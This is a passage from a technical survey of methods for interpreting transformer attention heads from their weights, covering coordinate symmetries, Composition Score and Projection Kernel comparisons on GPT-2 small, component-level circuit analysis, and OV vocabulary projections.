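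All of this assumes that the heads belong to one model and so share a residual stream. Separately trained models have different residual coordinates, so Theus and colleagues also use Procrustes alignment to find one rotation for the whole stream, based on all the weights that read from it or write to it. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, do the same before matching heads by their QK and OV matrices.

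Both projects aim to average the weights of separately trained models, which normally ruins performance. Theus and colleagues aligned two GPT-2 models, refined the alignment by training it, and could then interpolate linearly between the two sets of weights with little or no rise in the loss. Li and Shen got a near-zero rise for language models with 160 million parameters and a small one for models with billions. Much of the apparent distance between such models therefore comes from their using different coordinates, although the alignment covered the MLPs as well as the attention heads.

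### Shared directions in BERT

Cordonnier and colleagues applied the product approach to BERT-base, whose heads have the same dimensions as those of GPT-2 small, to find out whether heads in a layer rely on the same features of the input. For each head, they measured how many dimensions it takes to capture most of the energy (the sum of squared singular values) of the query-key product. Single heads were not low rank, as their energy was spread widely over the 64 available dimensions.

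They then concatenated the query matrices of all 12 heads in a layer, did the same with the key matrices, and multiplied the two. In the notation used here, that is the sum of the heads' QK matrices:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_{QK}^h$$

This sum could have a rank as high as 768, but about a third of those dimensions captured nearly all of its energy. If the heads used entirely separate directions with similar strength, capturing that much would take most of the dimensions. Cordonnier and colleagues conclude that the heads learn to focus on the same subspaces.

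The sum is valid to measure, since no choice of A for any head can change it, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. The model never computes this sum, because each head applies softmax to its own scores. Heads with opposite QK matrices would cancel out in the sum. A few heads with much larger QK matrices than the rest would dominate its energy, and four heads of 64 dimensions can fill a third of the 768 dimensions.

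Their other experiments make the sharing more believable. They built a layer in which all heads use one query matrix $\tilde{W}_Q$ and one key matrix $\tilde{W}_K$, and each head has only its own list of weights $m_h$ for the shared dimensions:

$$\text{score}_h(i, j) = x_i^T \tilde{W}_Q^T \, \mathrm{diag}(m_h) \, \tilde{W}_K x_j$$

Ordinary attention is the special case where each head gives a weight of 1 to its own 64 dimensions and 0 to the others. By learning these weights instead, Cordonnier and colleagues could shrink the query and key projections to a quarter of their size without losing accuracy. Heads can evidently use shared directions, but they don't necessarily have the same function, since two heads can weight the same directions very differently.

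### Gradient norms have the same problem

Some pruning methods rank heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, assuming that a large gradient marks an important head. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that the gradient's size also depends on the coordinates. Multiplying $W_Q$ by c and dividing $W_K$ by c doesn't change what the head computes, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. If no gradient is zero, choosing c separately for each head can produce any ranking.

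Kim rescaled heads in this way in several trained text classifiers and confirmed that their predictions stayed the same. Across 66 tests, each on one layer, the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common. In the most extreme case, the two rankings gave sets of heads to prune that differed in 4 of 22 heads. One pruned model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%, about the same as guessing.

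Those rescalings were deliberate. The public models that Kim checked were close to balanced, needing scale factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to even out the paired matrices. But in separate tests on one model, even mild rescaling reduced the average overlap to 0.787, and some compression tools routinely rescale weights. Balancing the matrices before taking gradients removed the disagreement in every test, as did ablating the heads instead. The scores that Michel and colleagues used for pruning aren't affected, because their gates multiply a head's whole output, which rescaling doesn't change.

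### Rotary position embedding

In GPT-2, position is just part of $x_i$, so A can be any invertible matrix. Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which works inside the head. It divides the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score between positions i and j becomes

$$x_i^T W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K x_j$$

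where $R_n$ is a matrix with one 2 × 2 rotation per pair along its diagonal. Since $R_{j-i}$ now stands between the two weight matrices, A and its inverse no longer meet and cancel. The scores stay the same only if

$$A^T R_n A^{-T} = R_n$$

for every distance n, which means that A has to commute with all the rotations. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, A can't mix them. Within each pair it can only rotate and rescale, so it consists of blocks of the form

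$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

Each block has two free numbers, so a head with d_head = 64 has 64 degrees of freedom in its query and key matrices instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues prove that, for generic weights, no other freedom remains in these matrices apart from reordering heads. RoPE doesn't act on the value and output matrices, so their freedom is unchanged. The 90-degree rotation in the earlier example would still be allowed, because with d_head = 2 there is only one pair and all rotations of a plane commute, but doubling one coordinate and halving the other would not be.

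RoPE makes raw query and key matrices easier to compare but makes the QK matrix less informative, because $W_Q^T W_K$ gives the score only at distance zero. Swapping a fast-turning pair of coordinates with a slow-turning one in both the query and key matrices leaves the QK matrix unchanged but changes how the head responds to distance. A full comparison also needs the product $W_Q^T R_n W_K$ at other distances, or equivalently a separate comparison for each pair of coordinates.

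This restriction is easy to overlook. In *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) aligned two relatives of Llama 3.1 using Procrustes alignment, then added the weight changes behind one model's reasoning ability to the other. They describe an unrestricted rotation of queries and keys, but Llama uses RoPE, so most such rotations would change the attention scores. Alignment based on weights still raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks slightly, from 63.3 to 64.4. Both models descend from the same base model, so their coordinates may not have drifted far apart.

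### Shared keys, biases and normalisation

In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Transforming the shared key matrix affects every query head in the group, so they must all use the same A. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads per layer in 8 groups, with d_head = 128. Ignoring RoPE, Morrow calculates that grouping cuts the freedom to transform a layer's query and key matrices from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072. With RoPE, only 8 × 128 = 1,024 remain. The same sharing applies to values, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes in using these rotations to compress models. Within a group, a 90-degree rotation between two query matrices is a real difference, because both heads match their queries against the same keys. When engineers merge ordinary heads into groups, the heads' original matrices still cannot be compared directly, because training did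 not push them towards common coordinates.

GPT-2's heads also have bias vectors, which have to change along with the weights, with $b_Q$ becoming $A b_Q$ and $b_K$ becoming $A^{-T} b_K$. With biases included, the score is

$$x_i^T W_{QK} x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K$$

The last two terms don't depend on j, so they add the same amount to the score of every token that position i can attend to. Softmax ignores a constant shift, so the key bias has no effect. (This isn't true under RoPE if the model adds the bias before rotating, because the shift then varies with distance.) The query bias makes some tokens attract more attention whatever the query, so a complete description of where a head attends needs the vector $W_K^T b_Q$ as well as the QK matrix. The value bias contributes the same vector, $W_O b_V$, at every position because attention shares add up to one, so it can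 be treated as part of the layer's output bias. Bento points out that a measure based on the QK matrix can still respond to shifts that softmax ignores.

Layer normalisation means that even the products need some preparation. Besides rescaling the residual stream, it subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias. Li and Shen describe how to fold the gain and the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. For the query matrix this gives

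$$\hat{W}_Q = W_Q \, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma) \left( I - \tfrac{1}{d} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T \right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The key and value matrices get the same treatment, and the learned bias goes into the bias vectors. The bracket deletes the part of the matrix that would respond to the mean, which never reaches the head. Without this step, two heads that compute the same thing can have different QK matrices. Heads in the same layer at least share a gain, but those in different layers don't, so the raw products are least reliable for comparisons between layers.

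## Measuring similarity and connection between heads

Once the arbitrary coordinates are removed, comparing matrices of the same type, query with query or output with output, shows how similar two heads are. For example, comparing query matrices shows whether the heads' queries respond to the same parts of the residual stream. Comparing an earlier head's output matrix with a later head's query, key or value matrix shows whether the earlier head feeds the later one. Similarity and connection can easily differ. Two heads in the same layer can be very similar, but they run in parallel and so can't be connected. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, though the two do quite different things.

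### The Composition Score

Elhage and colleagues measure connection by multiplying the two heads' matrices together. Suppose an earlier head h attends to position m and adds $W_{OV}^{h} x_m$ to the residual stream at position j. When a later head h′ works out how much position i should attend to j, its score includes the term

$$x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{h'} W_{OV}^{h}\, x_m$$

If h writes only in directions that the keys of h′ ignore, the product of the two matrices is zero. If it writes in directions to which those keys respond strongly, the product is large. The Composition Score is the size of the product relative to the sizes of its factors:

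$$CS(W_{QK}^{h'}, W_{OV}^{h}) = \frac{\|W_{QK}^{h'} W_{OV}^{h}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{h'}\|_F\, \|W_{OV}^{h}\|_F}$$

This version measures K-composition, the influence of one head on another's keys. To measure the influence on queries (Q-composition), $W_{QK}^{h'}$ is replaced with its transpose, and for values (V-composition), with $W_{OV}^{h'}$. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. In V-composition, the two heads then behave like a single "virtual" head whose OV matrix is the product of theirs. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it uses only QK and OV matrices, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates inside either head.

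Even unrelated heads score above zero. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions averages 1/768, so two heads pointing in random directions typically score about $\sqrt{1/768}$, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

They applied this to a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The only connections clearly above chance were K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were induction heads. The diagram they first published contained an error from a software bug, which they later flagged. Yamagiwa and colleagues reran the experiment on a public model of the same kind, with 8 heads per layer, and found the connection again, but less clearly. They expected high scores between the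 best induction head and each of two previous-token heads, but only one of those pairs scored high, and many unrelated pairs scored fairly high.

The score does much worse on GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried it on pairs of heads that earlier experiments on the IOI task had shown to interact. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

One likely reason is the way the score weights different directions. Write the SVD of the earlier head's matrix with strengths $\sigma_j$ and output directions $u_j$, and that of the later head's matrix with strengths $\sigma'_i$ and input directions $v'_i$. Then

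$$CS^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \sigma_i'^2 \sigma_j^2\, (v_i'^T u_j)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i'^2\, \sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose a head writes in two directions, a with strength 10 and b with strength 1. One later head reads a and a third direction c equally strongly, and another reads b and c equally strongly. Each shares one direction with the earlier head, but the Composition Score is 0.70 for the first and 0.07 for the second. This difference would be right if the earlier head's inputs were spread evenly over all directions, but residual streams in trained models aren't spread evenly, and the head may rarely receive the input that it amplifies tenfold.

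### Principal angles and the Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues ignore the strengths and compare only the subspaces that the matrices span. For example, they compare the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head can write to with the 64-dimensional subspace that the later head's query reads from. The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the angle between the two unit vectors, one from each subspace, that have the largest dot product. Repeating the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen gives the other 63 angles. Two planes through the origin in ordinary space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0, and the second is the tilt between them.

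No search is needed in practice. Put an orthonormal basis of each subspace into the columns of a 768 × 64 matrix, U for one and U′ for the other. The singular values of $U^T U'$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The Projection Kernel is the sum of their squares:

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i = \|U^T U'\|_F^2$$

It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. If the subspaces lie along coordinate axes, it equals the number of axes they share, so both later heads in the example above would score 1.

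The Projection Kernel is the Composition Score applied to a different pair of matrices. Let $P = UU^T$ and $P' = U'U'^T$ be the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. A projection has 64 singular values of 1 and no others above zero, so $\|P\|_F^2 = \|P'\|_F^2 = 64$. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, which gives

$$\|P'P\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(P P' P' P) = \mathrm{tr}(PP') = PK$$

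Dividing by the norms leaves $CS(P', P)^2 = PK/64^2$, or

$$PK = \left(64 \cdot CS(P', P)\right)^2$$

The chance level follows from the same argument as before. The kernel adds up 64 × 64 squared dot products between basis vectors, each averaging 1/768 for random subspaces, so the expected value is $64^2/768 = 5.33$. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate standard deviation as well:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\, d_{head}^2\, (d - d_{head})^2}{d^2 (d-1)(d+2)}} \approx 0.11$$

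Some overlap between heads is unavoidable because GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 64 output dimensions each, or 9,216 in total, and they share a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

Real heads overlap more than that. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the average for matrices of the same type is 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above chance. That number of standard deviations shouldn't be read as a significance test, however. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that even the pairing closest to random, between one head's values and another's outputs, doesn't have the spread that the formula predicts.

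The pairings that depart most from the random distribution are more informative. There are 16 ways to pair a query, key, value or output matrix with another. The large departures were between outputs and the queries, keys and values that might read them, between matrices of the same type, and between queries and keys. Pairings with no obvious role in the computation, such as values with outputs, were much closer to random. So the overlaps follow the architecture, which is some evidence that they reflect how the heads use the residual stream.

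Yamagiwa and colleagues also criticise the Composition Score because it changes when the residual stream is stretched, with one head's matrix multiplied by A and the other's by the inverse of A. The Projection Kernel has the same weakness because stretching a space changes the angles in it, and only rotations leave the kernel unchanged.

### Tests on labelled heads

To test whether such scores reflect real structure, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared five of them on GPT-2 small against the head classes of the IOI circuit. They also labelled previous-token and induction heads that scored highly on repeated random tokens. In total, 36 of the model's 144 heads were labelled, including 12 that were not in the original classes.

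Besides the Projection Kernel and the Composition Score, they tried a simplified Composition Score that multiplies only the two matrices that meet in the residual stream, such as $W_Q^{h'} W_O^{h}$. The other two methods were linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes similarity. For CKA, write each matrix with 768 rows and 64 columns, and subtract the average column to get $W_c$. Then

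$$CKA = \frac{\|W_c W_c'^T\|_F^2}{\|W_c W_c^T\|_F\, \|W_c' W_c'^T\|_F}$$

Procrustes similarity finds the rotation of the 768-dimensional stream that best fits one head's matrix onto another's, then measures the remaining difference. This amounts to comparing two 64 × 64 tables, each holding the dot products between the columns of one head's matrix. The alignment that removes arbitrary coordinates is a different procedure, which rotates a head's 64 internal dimensions.

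CKA and Procrustes similarity are odd choices for comparing heads that share a residual stream. If one head reads from the first two coordinates and another from the third and fourth, with otherwise identical matrices, both measures give a perfect score of 1, even though the heads have no direction in common. Both scores can also change when a head's internal coordinates are rotated. Their results are still a useful baseline because they show how well a score can do without comparing directions.

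The connection test ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head and went down the list. At each point, precision is the share of heads encountered so far that have a label, and recall is the share of the 36 labelled heads already found. The area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC) is roughly the average precision. A random ordering would give about 36/144, or 0.25. These are the averages over output–query, output–key and output–value pairs, with two other small language models for comparison:

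| Score | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition Score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simplified Composition Score | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

In GPT-2 small, where the chance level is 0.25, the Composition Score is barely better than a random ordering. The Projection Kernel clearly beats chance for queries (0.446) and keys (0.451), but only slightly for values (0.289), where Procrustes similarity does best (0.428). The other two models have different numbers of labelled heads, so this chance level doesn't apply to them and their columns only show how the methods rank.

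CKA and Procrustes similarity probably do well in GPT-2 small largely because of layer depth. Their top-ranked pairs are concentrated in the late layers, where labelled heads are common (half of the heads in layer 10 have a label), and a score that only favoured late layers would also beat chance. Depth is less likely to explain the Projection Kernel's results, because its top pairs are spread more widely across layers and it keeps its lead in the other models.

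A score can do well on this test by ranking labelled heads highly, even if it connects the wrong ones to each other, so the individual connections are more informative. For each score, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 strongest connections of each type, 60 in all. Of these, 18 joined two labelled heads with the Projection Kernel and 3 did with the Composition Score, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Several of the 18 match the known circuit. For example, the S-inhibition head L8H10 connects to the queries of the name-mover L9H6 and of two backup name-movers, and the previous-token head L4H11 connects to the keys of induction heads.

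Folding layer normalisation into the weights, along with other weight simplifications that don't change the model's output, lowered this count from 18 to 17 for the Projection Kernel and from 3 to 0 for the Composition Score.

Other known connections are missing. The outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads overlap little with the keys of the S-inhibition heads they pass information to, and these links aren't even among the 30 strongest of each type. Comparing outputs with values works no better, since only one of the top 20 output–value links joins two labelled heads, and it runs from a name-mover to a backup name-mover.

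For similarity, Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether heads of the same class have more similar matrices than other pairs do. They compared queries with queries, keys with keys and so on, over all 10,296 pairs of heads. The Projection Kernel had an average PR-AUC of 0.047, against 0.038 for Procrustes similarity and 0.013 for the Composition Score. Chance is around 0.0014, because a class has only about 14 pairs on average. The gap between the Projection Kernel and the Composition Score is much smaller on ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random same-class pair scores higher than a random other pair, with 0.5 as chance. The Projection Kernel scored 0.809 and the Composition Score 0.785, so most of the Projection Kernel's advantage is at the very top of the ranking.

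The Projection Kernel's advantage also comes mostly from one class, induction heads. Its PR-AUC is 0.685 when comparing keys among the six induction heads, but its average over the other six classes is only about 0.017, below the 0.041 of Procrustes similarity. That second comparison is fragile because the two classes on which Procrustes similarity does best contain only four pairs in total. For previous-token heads, the Composition Score does better than either measure. The evidence that heads with the same job share subspaces is therefore good for induction heads and weak for the rest.

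Depth also confounds this test. Heads of the same class tend to be in neighbouring layers, and the Projection Kernel is usually above average for heads in the same layer, regardless of their function. A baseline that ranked pairs only by how close their layers are would show how much of the 0.809 could be due to depth alone.

The pattern is similar in the other two models, BLOOM and Qwen2. The Projection Kernel had the highest PR-AUC in both, at 0.027 in BLOOM and 0.032 in Qwen2, compared with 0.003 and 0.005 for the Composition Score. But in Qwen2 the Composition Score had a higher ROC-AUC than the Projection Kernel, 0.804 compared with 0.781.

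### L4H7 and identity heads

L4H7, a head without an IOI label, appeared repeatedly in the connections found with the Projection Kernel. To measure this, Yamagiwa and colleagues matched each head to the later head whose values overlapped most with its output, then added up the overlaps for each later head. L4H7 had the highest total, 228. They also matched each head's keys to the earlier head whose output overlapped most with them, then added up the overlaps for each earlier head. L4H7 again had the highest total, 264.

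A head that reads what many earlier heads write, and writes where many later heads read, seems to relay information between them. Yamagiwa and colleagues thought L4H7 might be an identity head, which attends from each token to itself and so passes on what is already at that position. They checked this by running the model on sequences of random tokens and averaging each token's attention to itself.

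L4H7 scored 0.358, the sixth highest in the model, which supports the guess only moderately. The clearest identity heads are in the first two layers (L0H3 scored 0.966), and L4H7 gives most of its attention to other tokens, at least on this kind of text. No other identity head ranks near the top for receiving connections, so being an identity head doesn't by itself explain why L4H7 is a hub.

It's also unclear what the relay is for. The residual stream already carries information forward, so a head that copies a token's content back to the same position seems redundant. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some heads that mostly attend to the current token may delete information by reading it and writing its negative. The overlap scores for L4H7 are compatible with either copying or deleting. Still, researchers learned something about this head from the weights that the IOI experiments had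 not revealed, and confirmed it with one small behavioural test.

### Splitting heads into components

Merullo and colleagues kept the Composition Score but applied it to pieces of a head. Each of the 64 terms $\sigma_j u_j v_j^T$ in an OV matrix's SVD is one component, which reads along one direction and writes along another. Scoring one component against a later head's matrix W′ gives

$$CS_j = \frac{\|W' \sigma_j u_j v_j^T\|_F}{\|W'\|_F\, \sigma_j} = \frac{\|W' u_j\|}{\|W'\|_F}$$

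The component's strength cancels, leaving only how strongly the later head reads the direction $u_j$. The score of the whole head is an average of these, weighted by strength:

$$CS^2 = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}\, CS_j^2$$

A narrow connection can have little effect on that average. Suppose one component has 1% of the weight and a score of 0.2, more than five times chance, while the rest are at chance. The score of the whole head then rises only from 0.036 to 0.041. The Projection Kernel isn't much better at detecting narrow connections. If two otherwise random subspaces share exactly one direction, the kernel's expected value rises from 5.33 to 6.17, which is easy to miss because ordinary pairs of heads vary by more than that.

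Merullo and colleagues tested this on the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small and the name-mover head L9H9, whose queries they affect. In each S-inhibition head, one component scored far above the others. In L8H6, component 2 (counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components. The S-inhibition heads' values also read strongly from two components of the duplicate-token head L3H0, a connection the Projection Kernel misses.

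A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the connection, so Merullo and colleagues tested this by deleting components. They set a component's singular value to zero, rebuilt $W_O$ and $W_V$ from what remained, and measured how much more L9H9 attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring component from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though removing it from L7H3 had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring component in each of these heads reduced the difference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only component 0, which has the largest singular value, reduced it to 0.04. The component with the largest singular value therefore wasn't the one carrying the signal, which is a good argument against weighting directions by singular value.

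They also tested what the signal encodes by replacing a head's entire output with a vector along the component's output direction and varying the vector's length and sign. They used 200 IOI sentences with the names in either order. With one sign, L9H9 attended less to whichever name came first, and with the other, less to whichever came second. Control components didn't have this effect. The signal encodes whether a name comes first or second and carries no information about who is named.

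These interventions can mislead, because pushing activations along a chosen direction may produce the expected output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues copied only the part of the activations in these channels from one sentence into another with the opposite answer. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. A direction optimised on data for this purpose reached 111.5% and 45.1%, so directions taken from the weights alone did nearly as well.

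The same channels matter outside the IOI task. The researchers gave the model a shopping list, then the same list in a different order with one item missing, and had it supply the missing item. When they set three inhibition channels to values suited to the position of the right answer, accuracy with three items rose from 64% to 86%. This shows that the channels help to control which item the model retrieves, but it isn't a way to improve the model, because the researchers needed to know the answer to choose the values.

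The method fails on the connection for which Elhage and colleagues designed the Composition Score. No component of the previous-token head L4H11 stands out against the keys of the induction head L5H5. A plausible reason is that a single direction can encode whether a name came first or second, but a previous-token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before, which takes many directions. The Projection Kernel treats all 64 dimensions equally and does detect this broad connection, so it is better to use the two methods together.

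Merullo and colleagues also tried to recover the IOI circuit without running the model. Starting from component 6 of L7H9, they looked for heads that feed into it and heads that it feeds into, and could see much of the circuit by eye. But they knew from earlier experiments which component to start from. Their search for new connections into L9H9, which found L8H3, was a fairer test. One of its components had the highest score of any in the earlier layers, and it had no known part in copying.

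The weights did not show what L8H3 does, so its behaviour had to be observed. It gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that suited the current verb, as "pork" suits "eating", and about 5% to one that didn't. Adding its output direction to the residual stream raised L9H9's attention to the same token, but only from 9% to 12% on average and not consistently. Examining the weights did reveal a connection worth investigating, but the function of that connection is still uncertain.

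RoPE poses a further problem because a single QK matrix no longer describes how queries interact with keys. Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately but didn't try it. The Projection Kernel already scores them separately. A rotation between the two matrices doesn't change the subspace either reads from, so the kernel remains well defined in Qwen2. Grouped-query attention is a bigger problem in that model, because heads that share a key matrix get identical scores and a ranking of the best-connected heads is no longer meaningful.

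### Blindness to sign

All the scores in this section square their dot products or take norms, so none of them can distinguish a matrix from its negative. Take a head whose OV matrix is a projection P, and another whose OV matrix is −P. With U as an orthonormal basis of the subspace, the first can have $W_O = U$ and $W_V = U^T$, and the second $W_O = -U$ and $W_V = U^T$. Their output subspaces are identical and so are their value subspaces, giving a Projection Kernel of 64 in both comparisons, the maximum. For any later head with matrix W′,

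$$\|W'(-P)\|_F = \|W'P\|_F$$

so their Composition Scores are equal too.

The two heads have opposite effects. Let d = 3 and let P keep the first two coordinates and set the third to zero. If both heads attend fully to a token whose vector is (2, 1, 5), the first writes (2, 1, 0) and the second writes (−2, −1, 0). Suppose the unembedding vector for that token is also (2, 1, 5). The first head then raises the token's logit by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, which makes it a copying head, and the second lowers it by 5, which makes it a suppression head.

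In GPT-2 small, the overlap between the output of the suppression head L10H7 and the queries of L11H10 is among the 20 highest of its type. This fits the finding that L11H10 does less once L10H7 has suppressed a token, but the overlap would be just as high if L10H7 made L11H10 do more.

Yamagiwa and colleagues faced a version of the same problem when they labelled heads by the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to the output subspace. The top tokens for L10H6 include many words about politics, but the head could be promoting these words or suppressing them. The researchers tried to find out which by averaging the head's effect over ordinary text, but unrelated contexts diluted the average too much for them to interpret it.

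An SVD is unchanged if $u_j$ and $v_j$ both switch sign, so a component's score identifies a line in the residual stream but not which direction along it means "ignore the first name". Merullo and colleagues determined the direction by pushing activations both ways.

The weights do contain the sign, however. Comparing the OV matrices P and −P entry by entry gives a cosine of −1. Elhage and colleagues recognised that a large K-composition score didn't show whether their induction heads attended to matching tokens or avoided them. They therefore multiplied out the combined matrix so that it referred to pairs of tokens, and found that its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as matching requires.

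## Reading what a head writes from its OV matrix

Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices gives a signed score for every pair of tokens. The sign shows whether the head promotes or suppresses a token, which overlap scores can't show, and the scores refer to tokens instead of unlabelled directions. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV side the opaque half of a head, because one can plot an attention pattern, whereas a value vector is a list of unlabelled numbers. It proposes building heads that are legible by design. For existing models, the token scores are the most direct way to interpret the OV side.

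### From a matrix to a table of tokens

Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, whose column $e_s$ is the vector for token s, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix, whose row $u_t^T$ produces the logit of token t. Suppose a head gives all its attention to a position where the residual stream is still just $e_s$. It then writes $W_{OV} e_s$. Leaving aside the final layer normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so this output directly changes the logit of t by $u_t^T W_{OV} e_s$. The scores for all pairs together are

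$$M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

The matrix $M$ is the vocabulary projection of the OV matrix. It has a column for each token the head might attend to and a row for each token whose logit it might change. If the head gives a token 30% of its attention, the effects in that token's column are multiplied by 0.3. $M$ does not depend on the choice of coordinates inside the head. Rotating the whole residual stream also leaves $M$ unchanged, because $W_E$ and $W_U$ rotate with it.

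Elhage and colleagues derived this table for one-layer models without MLPs, where it describes a head's effect on the logits almost exactly. In a deeper model, earlier layers have already changed the vector that the head reads, and later layers may process what the head writes. People commonly address the first problem by passing each embedding through the model's first MLP before applying the OV matrix. This still requires no text, because an MLP works on one position at a time.

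Since heads add their outputs, one can also add their OV matrices. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) does this with selected heads in models that process both images and text. Applying the summed matrix to the vector at an image position approximates forcing all those heads to attend there. The unembedding then turns the result into words.

### Two heads and four tokens

Take a residual stream with two coordinates. The first is 1 for French things and −1 for Egyptian ones, and the second is 1 for countries and −1 for capitals. "France" is then (1, 1), "Paris" (1, −1), "Egypt" (−1, 1) and "Cairo" (−1, −1). Let the unembedding use the same four vectors, and compare two heads:

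$$W_{OV}^{copy} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{capital} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the first head attends to "France", it writes (2, 1). The dot product of this with the vector for "France" is 3, and with the vector for "Paris" it is 1. The full table for the copying head is

| Logit of | attending to France | Paris | Egypt | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
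| France | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Egypt | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cairo | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

and for the country-to-capital head it is

| Logit of | attending to France | Paris | Egypt | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Paris | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Egypt | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cairo | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

The second head raises "Paris" most when it attends to "France", and "Cairo" most when it attends to "Egypt". It also maps capitals back to countries, because it flips the second coordinate. The copying head raises "Paris" a little when it attends to "France", because the two tokens have similar vectors.

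### The eigenvalue test for copying

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, so it needs summarising. Elhage and colleagues concentrated on copying, which maps a vector to itself and is therefore easier to detect than most functions. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens v for which $Mv = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. It might consist of plural words with positive entries and singular words with negative ones, in which case words of each kind raise the logits of their own kind and lower those of the other. A copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which gives the score

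$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

This is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and near 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many of each. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. Computing the score doesn't require building the table, because the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues. In the example, the copying head has eigenvalues of 8 and 4 and scores 1, while the country-to-capital head has 8 and −4 and scores 0.33.

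By this test, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with their inspection of the tables. They regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence but not proof. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is a perfect 1, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

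Checking the diagonal of M, which holds each token's effect on its own logit, is also an incomplete test. The country-to-capital head has a positive diagonal throughout, though it mainly promotes a different token. The two tests are related, since the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal. A third test, counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, would separate the two toy heads correctly.

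Copying is hard to test for partly because it has no sharp definition. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than whole tokens. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. If a head scores near zero, the test also doesn't show what it does instead of copying.

### Singular vectors as word lists

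Millidge and Black (2022) introduced a method that can also detect functions other than copying. They took the SVD of the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = \sum_j \sigma_j u_j v_j^T$, multiplied each output direction $u_j$ by the unembedding matrix, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. In GPT-2 medium, many of the lists had an obvious theme. One head's lists covered writing, recordings, newspapers and Twitter, and another head had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. Random matrices gave no such themes.

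These lists can explain surprising behaviour. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had found in the language model Pythia-1.4B. The head affected whether the model gave a country's real capital or a false one stated in the prompt, but changing its strength worked poorly on questions about other subjects. The head's word lists were mostly about geography, which suggested a reason.

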